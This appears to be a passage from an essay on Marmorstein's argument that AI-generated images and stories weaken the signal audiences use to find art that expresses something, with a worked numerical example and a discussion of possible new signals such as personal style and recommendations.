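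This could happen even if the amount of meaningful art increased. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were once 100 beautiful pictures, 60 of them made by someone with something to express. People then add 900 beautiful generated pictures, of which 90 express something. There are now 150 meaningful pictures instead of 60, but they make up only 15% of the beautiful ones. A viewer who stops looking closely is sensibly saving time, but will miss more meaningful pictures than before.

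Marmorstein's argument is mainly about the relation between audience and artist, though a missing signal can also affect the experience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a story about grief written by one of the company's models. The story seemed technically excellent to Marmorstein but bored him, and he admits he might have found meaning in it if he had believed a renowned author wrote it.

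Marmorstein expects artists to develop new signals, such as recognisable personal styles, as generators give them more control. He also advises people to rely more on friends and reviews. These could help, but a signal works only while it is hard to fake. If audiences began to trust sketches and videos of work in progress, people would soon generate those too. A friend's recommendation is harder to fake, but it mainly shows that the friend liked the work. Effort is also only a sign of conviction, as Marmorstein says, and plenty of people have worked for years on paintings without having anything to express.

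He doesn't think everything beautiful has to be art. He enjoyed seeing his family photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, much as he would enjoy a funhouse mirror. He calls a poem he wrote in 2019 art because he was trying to communicate a particular feeling. He later added a Midjourney picture and a synthetic voice to read the poem, but says these probably don't count as art, since he only wanted them to illustrate the words and be beautiful.
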